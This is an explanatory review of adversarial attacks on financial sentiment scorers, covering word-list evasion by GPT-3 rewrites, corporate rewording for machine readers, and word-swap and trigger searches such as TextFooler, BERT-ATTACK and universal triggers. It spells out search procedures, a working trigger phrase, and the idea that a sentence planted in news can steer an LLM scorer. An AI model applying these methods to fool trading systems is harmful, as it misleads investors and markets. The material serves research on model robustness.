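# Adversarial attacks on financial sentiment models: how changes to text or prompts flip their outputs

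## How financial text becomes a sentiment score, and what counts as an attack

Financial sentiment analysis uses software to judge whether a text is good or bad news for a company. The text may be a news story, a regulatory filing, a transcript of a call with analysts or a social media post. The output is a sentiment score, either a label (positive, neutral or negative) or a number, often between -1 and 1. Academics use these scores to study how share prices respond to news. Trading firms use them to decide what to buy and sell, sometimes with no person reading the text first, so anyone who can influence the text has a reason to care how it is scored. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the text, or to the instructions that accompany it, that produces a wrong score. In 2023, for example, Markus Leippold used GPT-3, a general language model, to reword negative financial sentences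 so that software that counts negative words no longer detected them.

### Three kinds of scorer

The dictionary method is the simplest. Someone draws up a list of positive words and a list of negative words, and a program counts how many of each occur in the text. With P positive and N negative words, the usual formula is

tone = (P − N) / (P + N)

The result is 1 if all the listed words in the text are positive, -1 if all are negative, and 0 if the two balance. The lists have to suit the field. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found in 2011 that a general-purpose Harvard word list misclassified many terms in financial use, and published their own. *SEntFiN 1.0* (Sinha, Kedas and colleagues, 2023) describes the Loughran-McDonald dictionary as having six categories (positive, negative, uncertain, litigious, strong modal and weak modal), of which only the positive and negative words enter the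 formula.

Counting words ignores how they fit together. "Profit" is neither good nor bad until the reader knows whether profit rose or fell. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013) tries to build this into the word lists by marking 252 financial terms as good news when the quantity rises and 95 as bad news when it rises. *Large language models in finance* (Kirtac and Germano, 2025) gives the headline "Apple reports record revenue despite concerns over supply chain disruptions". If "concerns" and "disruptions" are the only listed words, a plain count gives a tone of -1, although most investors would probably take the headline as good news.

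A fine-tuned classifier learns from examples instead. Its developers take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on sentences that people have labelled. FinBERT is the best-known example in finance, though several models share that name. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Cioboata and Bildea, 2026) reports that the one Araci released in 2019, distributed as ProsusAI/finbert, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters.

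The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Profit" is one token, while the rarer "Österreichische" becomes five. Each token is converted to a list of 768 numbers, and the model's layers then adjust each list based on the others, so "profit" ends up with different numbers beside "rose" than beside "fell". The list for a special token at the start summarizes the whole text. This list is the text's embedding, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. A last layer turns the embedding into three raw scores, one for each label, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In Kirtac and Germano's example, raw scores of 2.5 for positive, 1.2 for neutral and -0.5 for negative become probabilities of about 0.76, 0.21 and 0.04, so the model labels the text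 "positive". The 0.76 measures the model's confidence in that label, not how good the news is.

An edit must close a gap of 1.3 between the raw scores to change this label from positive to neutral, and a gap of 3.0 to change it to negative. Any change of label is a flip. A flip between positive and negative is a polarity reversal, which is usually harder to produce and does more damage to a trade.

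FinGPT, an open-source family of models that Yang, Liu and Wang introduced in 2023, uses fine-tuning in the same way but starts from much larger general models. These models write their answer as a word.

A general language model can also score sentiment from a prompt, without fine-tuning or labelled examples. *DatedGPT* (2026), a study of models trained only on text from before a fixed date, uses a typical prompt that asks the model to class a headline as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the most likely word serves as the score. But the wording of the prompt can change the answer. The instruction and the headline also enter the model as one continuous stretch of text, so a sentence planted in the news can work as an instruction.

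### The labelled texts behind the experiments

Experimenters need correct labels to tell whether a score is wrong, and most of these labels come from three public collections. Malo and colleagues built one of them, Financial PhraseBank, by having 16 people with a business education label about 5,000 sentences from financial news and company press releases. The labelers judged each sentence from an investor's point of view. Araci used PhraseBank to train FinBERT, so high accuracy on PhraseBank is weak evidence that FinBERT will do well on unfamiliar text.

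Twitter Financial News Sentiment is larger and rougher. The copy on the data-hosting site DagsHub has 11,932 tweets, each labeled bearish, bullish or neutral. The dataset's maker, who asks users to credit Ricky Costa, says in waang's discussion thread *Need more information about this dataset* that the tweets came through Twitter's API and that the labels are the maker's own. Some of the apparent errors that models make on it may therefore be disagreements with one person's judgment.

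SEntFiN, from Sinha and colleagues, contains 10,753 headlines with a separate sentiment label for each company or other entity mentioned. In 1,233 of the 2,847 headlines with at least two entities, the news is better for one entity than for another. A single score for one of these headlines is therefore wrong for at least one entity, even without an attack.

### From a score to a trade

A score on its own moves no money. Between the text and the order lies a trading pipeline, which Kirtac (2026), in *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading*, sets out in unusual detail. Reduced to five steps, it runs like this:

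1. Collect the news and record when each item became public. Kirtac starts with 3,129,924 US items from January 2010 to January 2026.
2. Match each item to a company. Kirtac drops stories about several firms, then near-copies of stories about the same firm from the previous five trading days, which leaves 1,122,475 items. Removing shares that are too hard to trade brings the number to 973,481.
3. Score each item.
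4. Combine the day's scores for each company into one, with more weight on later items.
5. Rank the companies and place the orders. Kirtac's simulated portfolio buys the top fifth and sells short the bottom fifth, meaning that it sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

An attacker who alters one story acts mainly on step 3, and the filtering and averaging around it can undo the work.

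Firms build sentiment models in the hope of much better forecasts. An early study, *Sentiment trading with large language models* (Kirtac and Germano, 2024), used 965,375 US news articles published between January 2010 and June 2023. Each article was labelled by whether the company's shares beat the market over three days, starting with the day of publication. OPT, an open language model from Meta, predicted that label correctly for 74.4% of the test articles and FinBERT for 72.2%. The Loughran-McDonald dictionary was right for 50.1%, about the same as random guessing. In a simulation with trading costs, a portfolio based on OPT had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to how much the returns vary) of 3.05, against 1.23 for one based on the dictionary.

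These numbers need some care. The labels here are price movements, not human judgements, so FinBERT's 72.2% is not comparable with its accuracy on PhraseBank. The test set was a random fifth of the articles, so the models trained on other articles from the same weeks, presumably often about the same events. The three days also include the day of publication, so an afternoon story reporting that a share fell that morning could count as a successful prediction of the fall.

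Kirtac fixed much of this in a September 2026 follow-up, which trains on older news and tests only on articles from June 2024 to January 2026. In that test, OPT scored 76.3%, the newer LLaMA-3 78.7% and the dictionary 50.3%. On public news and price data, LLaMA-3 reached only 61.2%. The ranking of the models is also not very stable. *Enhanced Financial Sentiment Analysis and Trading Strategy Development Using Large Language Models*, a workshop paper by Kirtac and Germano (2024), reported 63.2% for LLaMA-3, well below FinBERT. The dictionary performed poorly in all three papers.

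*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with much less encouraging results. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, masked company names and unsealed the outcomes for January to July 2026 only once. For S&P 500 companies, they measured the correlation, day by day, between a model's reading of the morning's news and the move in the share price. For three commercial models, the correlation was 0.074 to 0.077 for the move from the previous close to the market open, and about zero for the move after the open. By the time a trader could act on the news at the open, the price already reflected it. None of the registered strategies held up after trading costs and a correction for the number of variants tried.

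The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Kirtac counts the same day's return for stories published before the market opens, and the database behind those returns normally measures them from one close to the next. If so, the gains include the overnight jump, which Dehkordi and colleagues found a trader at the open could not capture. Kirtac's sample also includes many smaller companies, and the follow-up finds stronger effects in shares that are harder to trade. *DatedGPT* adds that models with no access to later text still predict next-day returns. For one of them, a typical increase in the score went with an extra return of 0.296 percentage points, compared with 0.353 for an ordinary model that may have seen text from after the headlines. The scores probably contain some information but yield considerably less profit than the 2024 figures suggest. This matters little to an attacker,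 because a firm that trades on its scores will trade on a wrong one too, whether or not the strategy makes money in the long run.

### When a changed text is an adversarial example

Not every wrong score is the result of an attack, and not every change of score is wrong. If a company rewrites "profit fell" as "profit rose", the score ought to change. Researchers therefore compare the model with a careful human reader. Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to a text x, h(x) for the label that the reader would give, and S(x) for the set of edited versions that the attacker is allowed to use. Starting from a text that the model gets right, so that f(x) = h(x), an edited text x' is an adversarial example if

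- x' is in S(x),
- f(x') ≠ f(x), and
- h(x') = h(x).

In an attack, the model's label changes while the human label stays the same. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives nearly this definition for text.

Asking people to label thousands of edited sentences is slow and expensive, so experimenters tend to choose an S(x) that should keep the meaning intact. They may allow only synonyms, limit the number of changed words or require that the two texts have similar embeddings. None of these rules guarantees that the human label stays the same. "Profit rose" and "profit fell" differ by only one word. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved more generally, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, that a measure of distance that always places texts or images with the same human label closer together than those with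 different labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Experimenters who check their edits only with software therefore assume that h(x') = h(x) without showing it. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, depends on that assumption and on whether the experimenters count every flip or only polarity reversals.

The opposite error occurs when the meaning changes but the score does not: f(x') = f(x) although h(x') ≠ h(x). Chen and colleagues call a model that makes this error "obstinate", and one whose output flips when the meaning has not changed "fickle". In finance, Cioboata and Bildea tested FinBERT by replacing words such as "profit" with their opposites. When "operating profit rose to EUR 145m" became "operating cost rose to EUR 145m", FinBERT still returned "positive". It kept its label for 288 of 317 sentences, though counting these as errors assumes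 that every swap reversed the meaning. Reducing one error can increase the other. Chen and colleagues trained a BERT model to withstand synonym swaps on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of those swaps fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym swaps, which succeed when the model misses the change in meaning, rose from 56% to 63%.

### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker can write

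In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's weights and embeddings and calculate which words raise or lower the score. This is realistic for ProsusAI/finbert and the Loughran-McDonald word lists, which are both publicly available. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the scores. Even that may not be possible against a trading firm, since firms have little reason to show their scores to outsiders. The attacker then has to develop the edit on a public model and hope it also works on the firm's private one.

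Control over the text varies just as much. Someone who posts on social media can write anything under their own name but cannot alter what others have written. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) presents an attack that works within that limit. It targets models that predict share prices from tweets, and it leaves the original tweet unchanged but adds a quote tweet with one word replaced. An intruder who tampers with a news feed can change any character in it but wants nobody to notice, so small edits are the most useful. A journalist can choose any headline that an editor will accept.

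The company itself has the most freedom to shape the text, and it doesn't need to break into any system because it writes its own press releases and filings. It may describe a bad quarter in whatever words it likes, as long as the facts stay true.

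## GPT-3 rewrites bad news to get past word lists

A press office can reword bad quarterly news by hand, but a language model can do it in seconds, and for thousands of sentences. In *Sentiment Spin*, Leippold (2023) tested how well GPT-3 could alter sentences to fool dictionary methods. The study used FinBERT only as a comparison and did not test GPT-3's own ability to judge sentiment.

The sentences came from Financial PhraseBank and already had human labels. On negative sentences, GPT-3's attacks on the dictionary approach succeeded close to 99% of the time. Context-aware models such as BERT (the Google model on which FinBERT builds) "remain robust", according to the working paper's abstract.

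The 99% success rate is hard to interpret because the abstract does not define success. Under a strict rule, the dictionary must score the original as negative and the rewrite as neutral or positive. A looser rule would count every rewrite that escapes a negative score, even if the original contained no listed word. The rate also depends on whether anyone checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning. GPT-3 can get past a word list by making the news vaguer, for example by turning "a loss of EUR 5 million" into "a demanding quarter". A person who reads only the second phrase would not learn of the loss either, so h(x') no longer equals h(x) and the rewrite is not an adversarial example. Counting such cases as successes could inflate the figure. The basic finding is still easy to believe, because English has many ways to report bad news without using the few thousand words on a list.

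### How one sentence gets through

Here is an invented example, not one of Leippold's sentences:

> Third-quarter sales declined to EUR 40 million from EUR 50 million a year earlier after the closure of the Turku plant.

"Declined" and "closure" are both on the Loughran-McDonald negative list. They are also among the words that companies have cut back most since the list came out, as Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* Suppose that no other word in the sentence is on either list. Then P = 0 and N = 2, and the formula gives

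tone = (0 − 2) / (0 + 2) = -1

which is the worst possible score. Now the company rewrites the sentence:

> Third-quarter sales were EUR 40 million, compared with EUR 50 million a year earlier, and the Turku plant no longer operates.

The amounts are the same and the plant is still shut. An investor reading the new version will see that sales are down by a fifth. The first version arguably hints at a cause and the second does not, but both are plainly bad news. If none of the new words is on a list, P and N are both 0 and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined. A program needs a rule for that case, and the obvious one is to return 0, or neutral.

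So far the score has flipped only from negative to neutral. Reversing its polarity takes one more word. If the company adds a polite remark about the plant's former staff that happens to contain one word from the positive list, then P = 1, N = 0 and the tone is 1. The score has moved from one end of the scale to the other, although the business news is the same.

The effect is this large only because the text is so short. Cao and colleagues count 1.63 listed negative words per 100 words in the average company filing, or about 163 in a filing of 10,000 words. Rewriting the Turku sentence would lower that count only to 161. Changing a headline's score takes one good rewrite, but to change the score of its annual report, a company has to avoid the listed words throughout.

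The attacker can also check the result in advance. quanteda's *data_dictionary_LoughranMcDonald*, a copy of the 2014 lists for a text-analysis program, has 2,355 negative entries and 354 positive ones. The Notre Dame Software Repository for Accounting and Finance's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* offers the current lists for download, with Python code to load them. If a trading firm uses the standard lists, this is a white-box attack that needs no contact with the firm. The attacker scores a draft, replaces the words that lower its score and scores it again. A person with a thesaurus could do the same, so GPT-3 mainly adds speed and fluent sentences.

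### Companies that write for machines

In the later version of the abstract, Leippold says the study was prompted by companies adapting their language to suit the growing number of investors who read with AI, and that some of this adaptation may be manipulation. The best evidence that companies adapt their language this way comes from Cao and colleagues, who studied the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

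The researchers first had to measure how many machines read a given company's reports. The SEC publishes the reports on its EDGAR website, whose logs for 2003 to mid-2017 show which internet address downloaded which filing. The researchers counted an address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day or if the logs marked it as a web crawler. For each new filing, they averaged the number of machine downloads that each of the company's filings from the previous four quarters received in its first week. They used the logarithm of that average to estimate how many machine readers the company could expect.

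Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or 78% of that year's total. Among identifiable investment firms, the hedge funds Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma were the heaviest users, but the top 20 firms together made only about 2.5 million downloads from 2004 to 2016. Not all machine downloads were for trading. In *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*, Loughran told Quartz that many downloaders are programmers looking for text to train their algorithms. Still, the measure does seem to capture some trading, since the first trade in a profitable direction came 13 to 22 seconds sooner after a filing appeared when expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher.

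The researchers could compare the periods before and after the Loughran-McDonald lists were published in 2011. From then on, a company with many machine readers had a specific set of words to avoid. It had no new reason to avoid the words on the older Harvard list, so that list works as a control. Loughran and McDonald's *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011) found that almost three-quarters of the words the Harvard list counts as negative in annual reports, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance.

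Cao and colleagues compared filings from 2004 to 2010 with filings from 2012 to 2016, about 158,500 in all. In simplified form, they estimated

N = b₁ × R × A + b₂ × R + controls

N is the number of listed negative words per 100 words, and R is the logarithm of expected machine downloads. A is 1 for filings after 2011 and 0 for earlier ones. The controls include company size, profitability, share-price volatility and non-machine downloads. The main coefficient, b₁, measures how the link between expected machine downloads and negative words changed after the lists were published.

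For the Loughran-McDonald words, b₁ was -0.062 when the researchers compared companies within an industry and -0.050 when they compared each company with itself. Multiplying b₁ by one standard deviation of R (1.763, or roughly six times as many downloads) gives 0.09 to 0.11 fewer negative words per 100 after 2011, or about 10 of the 163 in a 10,000-word report. For the Harvard words, b₁ was 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero, in the first comparison and 0.029 in the second. Companies with many machine readers therefore used fewer Loughran-McDonald words but, if anything, slightly more Harvard words, so they did not become more cheerful in general. Cao and colleagues read this as a sign that managers were swapping synonyms.

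Use of "restatement" fell by the largest percentage, followed by "declined", "misstatement", "closure" and "late". The ten words that fell most dropped by between 10% and 35%. Some of this could reflect the recovery from the financial crisis, when companies presumably had less to restate and restructure, but the result held after the researchers controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced changes of chief executive. They also compared the top and bottom thirds of companies by machine readership, which followed similar trends until 2011 and diverged afterwards. The 2011 date is slightly imprecise because Loughran and McDonald's paper had circulated online since 2009, but companies that reacted early would make the measured change smaller.

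Two further comparisons suggest that companies avoid the listed words deliberately. Companies whose outside fundraising rose most have the most to gain from a good score, and they shifted away from the listed words, relative to the Harvard ones, about a third more than other companies did. That difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.07). Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits have more to lose from euphemism, and their shift was 40% smaller (p = 0.03).

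Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, was coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up. Quartz reports that a Canadian insurer ran its drafts through IBM's Watson software to check their sentiment. T-Mobile's investor relations team kept changes in wording between reports to a minimum because it knew that some programs look for them.

None of this demonstrates an attack in the strict sense. The study counts words across thousands of filings and does not compare two wordings of the same fact, so it cannot show that a careful reader would have judged the old and new wording alike. The average effect, about 5% of the listed words, is also much smaller than the change from having GPT-3 rewrite every negative sentence. Some changes companies make for machine readers are harmless or even helpful, such as formatting tables so that programs can extract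 the numbers.

### What the FinBERT comparison can show

Leippold concludes that context-aware models remain robust. Unsurprisingly, they did much better than dictionaries on these sentences. FinBERT processes the whole sentence, so "no longer operates" can count against the company even if nobody has classed "operates" as a negative word.

GPT-3's rewrites targeted the word lists, not FinBERT. The attack looks for a rewrite that a person still reads as bad news but the word list doesn't label negative, whatever label FinBERT gives it. FinBERT is robust on a sentence only if it agrees with the human label on every rewrite the attacker is allowed to make, including those chosen because they fool FinBERT. Its error rate on sentences written to fool a word list is therefore a lower bound on its error rate under a direct attack. An attacker who scored each draft with FinBERT and kept only those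 that lowered its probability for "negative" would do at least as well.

Another weakness of the test is that the correct label for the negative sentences is "negative" both before and after the rewrite, so a model that called every sentence negative would get a perfect result. FinBERT is much better than that, but Cioboata and Bildea found that it also tends to keep its label when the meaning is reversed, so a steady label is only partial evidence that it has understood the new wording. The choice of data may also have helped FinBERT, if the version in the comparison was Araci's, which was trained on PhraseBank.

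In a later paper, *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) found FinBERT and FinGPT susceptible to paraphrases aimed at the models themselves.

Companies may have begun to adapt to such models as well. Cao and colleagues ran a second before-and-after test around Google's publication of BERT in 2018. They labeled each sentence in the section of the annual report where management discusses its results, using a FinBERT by Yang, Siy UY and Huang that is a different model from Araci's. The EDGAR logs had ended by then, so they measured machine readership by the share of a company's stock held by investors who advertise AI jobs, and by the supply of IT graduates in the states where its investors are. By both measures, the share of negative sentences fell more after 2018 at companies with more machine readers.

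This evidence is weaker than the 2011 result because the data end in 2019, only one year after the event. The version of FinBERT used for labelling dates from 2020, so companies could hardly have tested their 2019 reports on it. They might have used similar tools or learned to write more blandly. Alternatively, investors with AI staff might have held companies that were having a better year. But if the effect is real, text written for machine readers can shift FinBERT's scores even if nobody targets FinBERT specifically.

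The comparison in *Sentiment Spin* does support the narrower claim that FinBERT is a much safer choice than the Loughran-McDonald dictionary when a writer is avoiding the dictionary's words. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that many companies do this.

### What a public list is still good for

People who use dictionaries know that they are crude, but defend them mainly because anyone can see how a score was calculated. An analyst who gets a tone of -1 for the first Turku sentence can point to "declined" and "closure" and decide whether those words should count. A FinBERT probability can't be traced to particular words as easily.

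The second defence of word lists is that they are reproducible. Two researchers with the same filings and the same version of the list will get the same scores. The Notre Dame repository makes this easier by recording the year each sentiment word joined the list and, if it was removed, the year it left. Word lists are also fast. Loughran told Quartz that former students at banks and hedge funds sometimes tell him how glad they are to have the list, because annual reports are very long and they want a quick sense of the tone.

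These are real advantages, but the first also makes the attack so easy, because a company can trace a bad score to two words just as an analyst can. A company writing in 2005 could not avoid the words on a list that did not yet exist, so the dictionary remains a reasonable tool for studying old filings. Comparing filings from before and after 2011 is riskier. If companies reported the same news with fewer listed words afterwards, counting those words will show an improvement that never took place, and the error will be largest for the companies whose filings machines read most.

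The list seems to have lost some of its predictive value. Cao and colleagues report that negative tone, as measured by the Loughran-McDonald list, predicted share returns less well after 2011. They say this is consistent with companies gaming the list, but add that trading signals often fade after publication because other investors start using them. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* tracks changes in the language around the list's negative words and finds that these words became less negative over time in annual reports. That could happen if companies used words like "restructuring" only for routine matters and found other phrases for serious ones, though words can also lose their force through ordinary use.

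García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, build word lists from share price movements, counting a word as negative if prices tend to fall when it appears. Their lists also include pairs of words, which capture a little context, and they predict price movements better than the Loughran-McDonald lists on data not used to build them. A trading firm could build such a list privately and rebuild it every year. If companies began to write "no longer operates" instead of "closure" and their shares still fell, the new phrase would eventually be added to the list. The firm's analysts could still trace a score to particular words. However, outsiders could not reproduce the score, and an academic study that published its list would give companies new words to avoid.

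The law also limits how much companies can reword bad news. Their disclosures have to meet regulatory standards, and as Quartz points out, there are only so many acceptable ways to announce bad news, so the programs will eventually learn them. Companies have even less room to disguise numbers. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Cao, Liang and Moon argue that financial statements are easier to verify than tone, and that machine readers could therefore leave managers with less discretion over those statements. If a figure falls from EUR 50 million to EUR 40 million, a company can avoid the word "declined", but both amounts have to appear in its accounts, where a program can calculate the difference.

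## Searching for word changes that flip a classifier

How much the word "declined" lowers FinBERT's score depends on the rest of the sentence, so an attacker can't work from a fixed list of words to avoid, as they could against the Loughran-McDonald dictionary. They have to try many edits to find one that works, and can use a program to automate the search.

*TextAttack* (2020), which introduced a software library for these attacks, describes each one as a search with four parts:

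- The goal defines success, for example any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
- The transformation supplies the edits, such as replacing a word with one of its 50 closest neighbours in meaning.
- The constraints reject edits that damage the text, for instance by requiring the same part of speech or a similar sentence embedding.
- The search method determines which edits to try and in what order.

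The transformation and the constraints together define S(x), and the search never checks the human label h(x').

Text is harder to attack than images. An attacker can make every pixel of an image lighter or darker, too slightly for anyone to see, and use calculus to find the changes that do the most damage. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, since no word is one per cent of the way from "fell" to "rose". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never indistinguishable. A reader can therefore, in principle, notice every change of wording. The number of possible changes is also very large. A 20-word sentence with 50 possible replacements for each word has 1,000 versions with one word changed, 475,000 with two and more than 10^34 in all.

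### From gradients to masked words

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the calculus but used it only to estimate what a swap would do. In their method, each word enters the model as a list with one place for every word in the vocabulary. The list has a 1 in that word's own place and zeros everywhere else, so replacing word a with word b moves the 1 from a's place to b's. Let J be the model's loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. The gradient of J gives the rate at which the loss would change if each place in the list changed slightly. The estimated effect of the swap is therefore

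change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

and the program picks the swap with the highest estimate. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word sentence allows about 600,000 single swaps. Testing each would take 600,000 runs of the model, but the gradient ranks them all after one run forward and one backward. The ranking is approximate, because a whole-word swap is not a small change. For several swaps, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the few best partial edits at each step and extends each of them.

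HotFlip worked very well on a model that reads text letter by letter. For word swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left common function words unchanged. Under these strict limits, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps per sentence, or 2% of the film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly. One example came from a scathing sentence that called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the label, though the sentence was still just as scathing.

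The gradient is available only in a white-box attack. TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the model's probabilities. It begins by deleting each word in turn to see how much the model depends on it. Write F_Y(X) for the probability that the model gives to the correct label Y for text X, and X∖w for the text without word w. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the word's importance score is

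I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to Z, the score also includes the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

Suppose a model gives "Operating profit fell sharply in the quarter" a probability of 0.90 for negative and 0.04 for positive. Without "fell", the figures become 0.25 and 0.60, so the label flips and the score of "fell" is 0.65 + 0.56 = 1.21. Without "quarter", the probability of negative might slip to 0.89, for a score of 0.01. TextFooler would start with "fell" and then follow these steps:

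1. Take up to 50 words with embeddings close to that of the chosen word.
2. Keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each one into the sentence and drop it if the embedding of the whole sentence moves too far.
4. If any remaining word flips the label, use the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stop. Otherwise, make the swap that most lowers the probability of the correct label and go on to the next most important word.

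Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews. A fine-tuned BERT model labelled 86.0% of the reviews correctly before the attack and 11.5% after it, so the search succeeded on about 87% of the reviews that BERT had got right. It changed 16.7% of the words, or about three in a typical 20-word review, and queried the model 166 times per review. When the researchers changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still got 68.3% right, so much of the attack's effect comes from using the importance score to choose words. MR has no neutral label, so every flip is between positive and negative.

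TextFooler looks up synonyms without regard to the sentence around them. Two 2020 papers instead use BERT to find replacements that fit the context. BERT was trained to predict masked (hidden) words, so it can suggest words for any position in a sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks a word, or adds a mask beside it, and uses BERT to fill the gap. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) uses masking only to rank the words by importance. It then gives BERT the complete sentence and takes the most likely words for each position, because masking would hide the original word. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

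Li and colleagues' attack reduced a BERT model's accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words. TextFooler reduced it to 13.6%, but changed 6.1% of the words and needed two and a half times as many queries. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, changing "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend" flipped the label from positive to negative. On the MR dataset, Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack left BERT's accuracy at 44% when it only replaced words, compared with 31% for TextFooler. When it also inserted new words, accuracy fell to 19%.

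A word that fits the context may still have the wrong meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may well suggest replacing "good" with "bad". They filter the suggestions by sentence similarity. Li and colleagues remove antonyms with a dictionary, but admit that some antonyms and irrelevant words get through. The problem is probably worse in financial news, since "rose" and "fell" fit equally well into most sentences about profit.

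These searches tailor each edit to one model, and the altered text often fails to fool another. Jin and colleagues tested two simpler models on long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, and the models still labelled 84% and 85% of them correctly. Li and colleagues found that a larger BERT model correctly labelled 86% of texts altered to fool the smaller one. An attacker who can't query a trading firm's model is therefore much less likely to fool it than the main reported results suggest, unless the firm uses a public model such as ProsusAI/finbert unchanged.

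### What people make of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues had two judges label 100 altered MR reviews, which were made to fool a simpler model than BERT. The judges' labels agreed with those for the originals 92% of the time. The altered reviews averaged 0.91 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means "similar" and 0 means "dissimilar".

Morris and colleagues thought asking about similarity was too lenient, because people may call two sentences similar if they differ by only a few words. They instead asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of GeneticAttack, an older synonym attack, averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". These edits made the review itself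 more negative, so the model's switch from positive to negative is hardly an error.

They then tightened TextFooler's constraints until people generally agreed that the edits kept the meaning. This required a cosine similarity, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction, of at least 0.9 between the swapped words and 0.98 between the sentences. They also added a grammar checker. Against BERT, the share of attempts that found a flip collapsed:

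| Reviews | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning preserved (1–5), original | Meaning preserved (1–5), strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

A better search would probably not have found many more flips within the strict limits. GeneticAttack's search method, which improves a population of edits over many rounds, raised the success rate on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0%, with more than 160 times as many queries. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. Their conclusion applies to single-word swaps, and a language model that paraphrases whole sentences has far more wordings to choose from.

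*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common ways of generating replacements often produce words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, partly because a thesaurus mixes the different senses of a word. It also found that the grammar checker used to filter such texts misses most wrong verb endings, so texts that pass may still contain obvious mistakes. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged more than 3,000 original and altered texts from nine attacks. They recognized 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

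Human readers rejected between half and 70% of the examples they checked for *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a test set built from many kinds of attack. That is still a lot, but the paper's breakdown does not support the widely quoted claim in its abstract that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people as well. The researchers discarded 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, because the edits failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Of the rest, they dropped 30% to 40% because the readers disagreed with one another and another 20% to 30% because the readers' majority label had changed.

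Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for human readers. Garg and Ramakrishnan's edits that both replaced and inserted words had higher similarity scores than those that only replaced words, but people found the edited text less natural and labelled it less accurately. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a competition entry, reports a large gap between its automatic scores and a manual check, in which only 11% of the examples kept their meaning.

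An attack on a sentiment model can still be valid despite some of these failures. A review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly negative. Clumsy wording matters little if no person reads the text before the trade. In a company's press release, the facts have to survive the rewrite as well as the sentiment, so the relevant swaps are those that meet Morris and colleagues' stricter standard.

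### Adding words instead of changing them

An attacker who cannot alter a text may still be able to put something next to it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short phrase that would flip a model's label on almost any text. They minimize the average loss for a chosen wrong label y* over a whole collection of texts t:

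minimize over trigger a: average of L(y*, f(a + t))

Here a + t is the text with the trigger in front. The search starts with "the the the" and repeatedly replaces the trigger's words, using HotFlip's estimate averaged over a batch of texts. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words so that the search could not return obvious choices such as "terrible". The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those three words to the front of positive film reviews lowered a small neural network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

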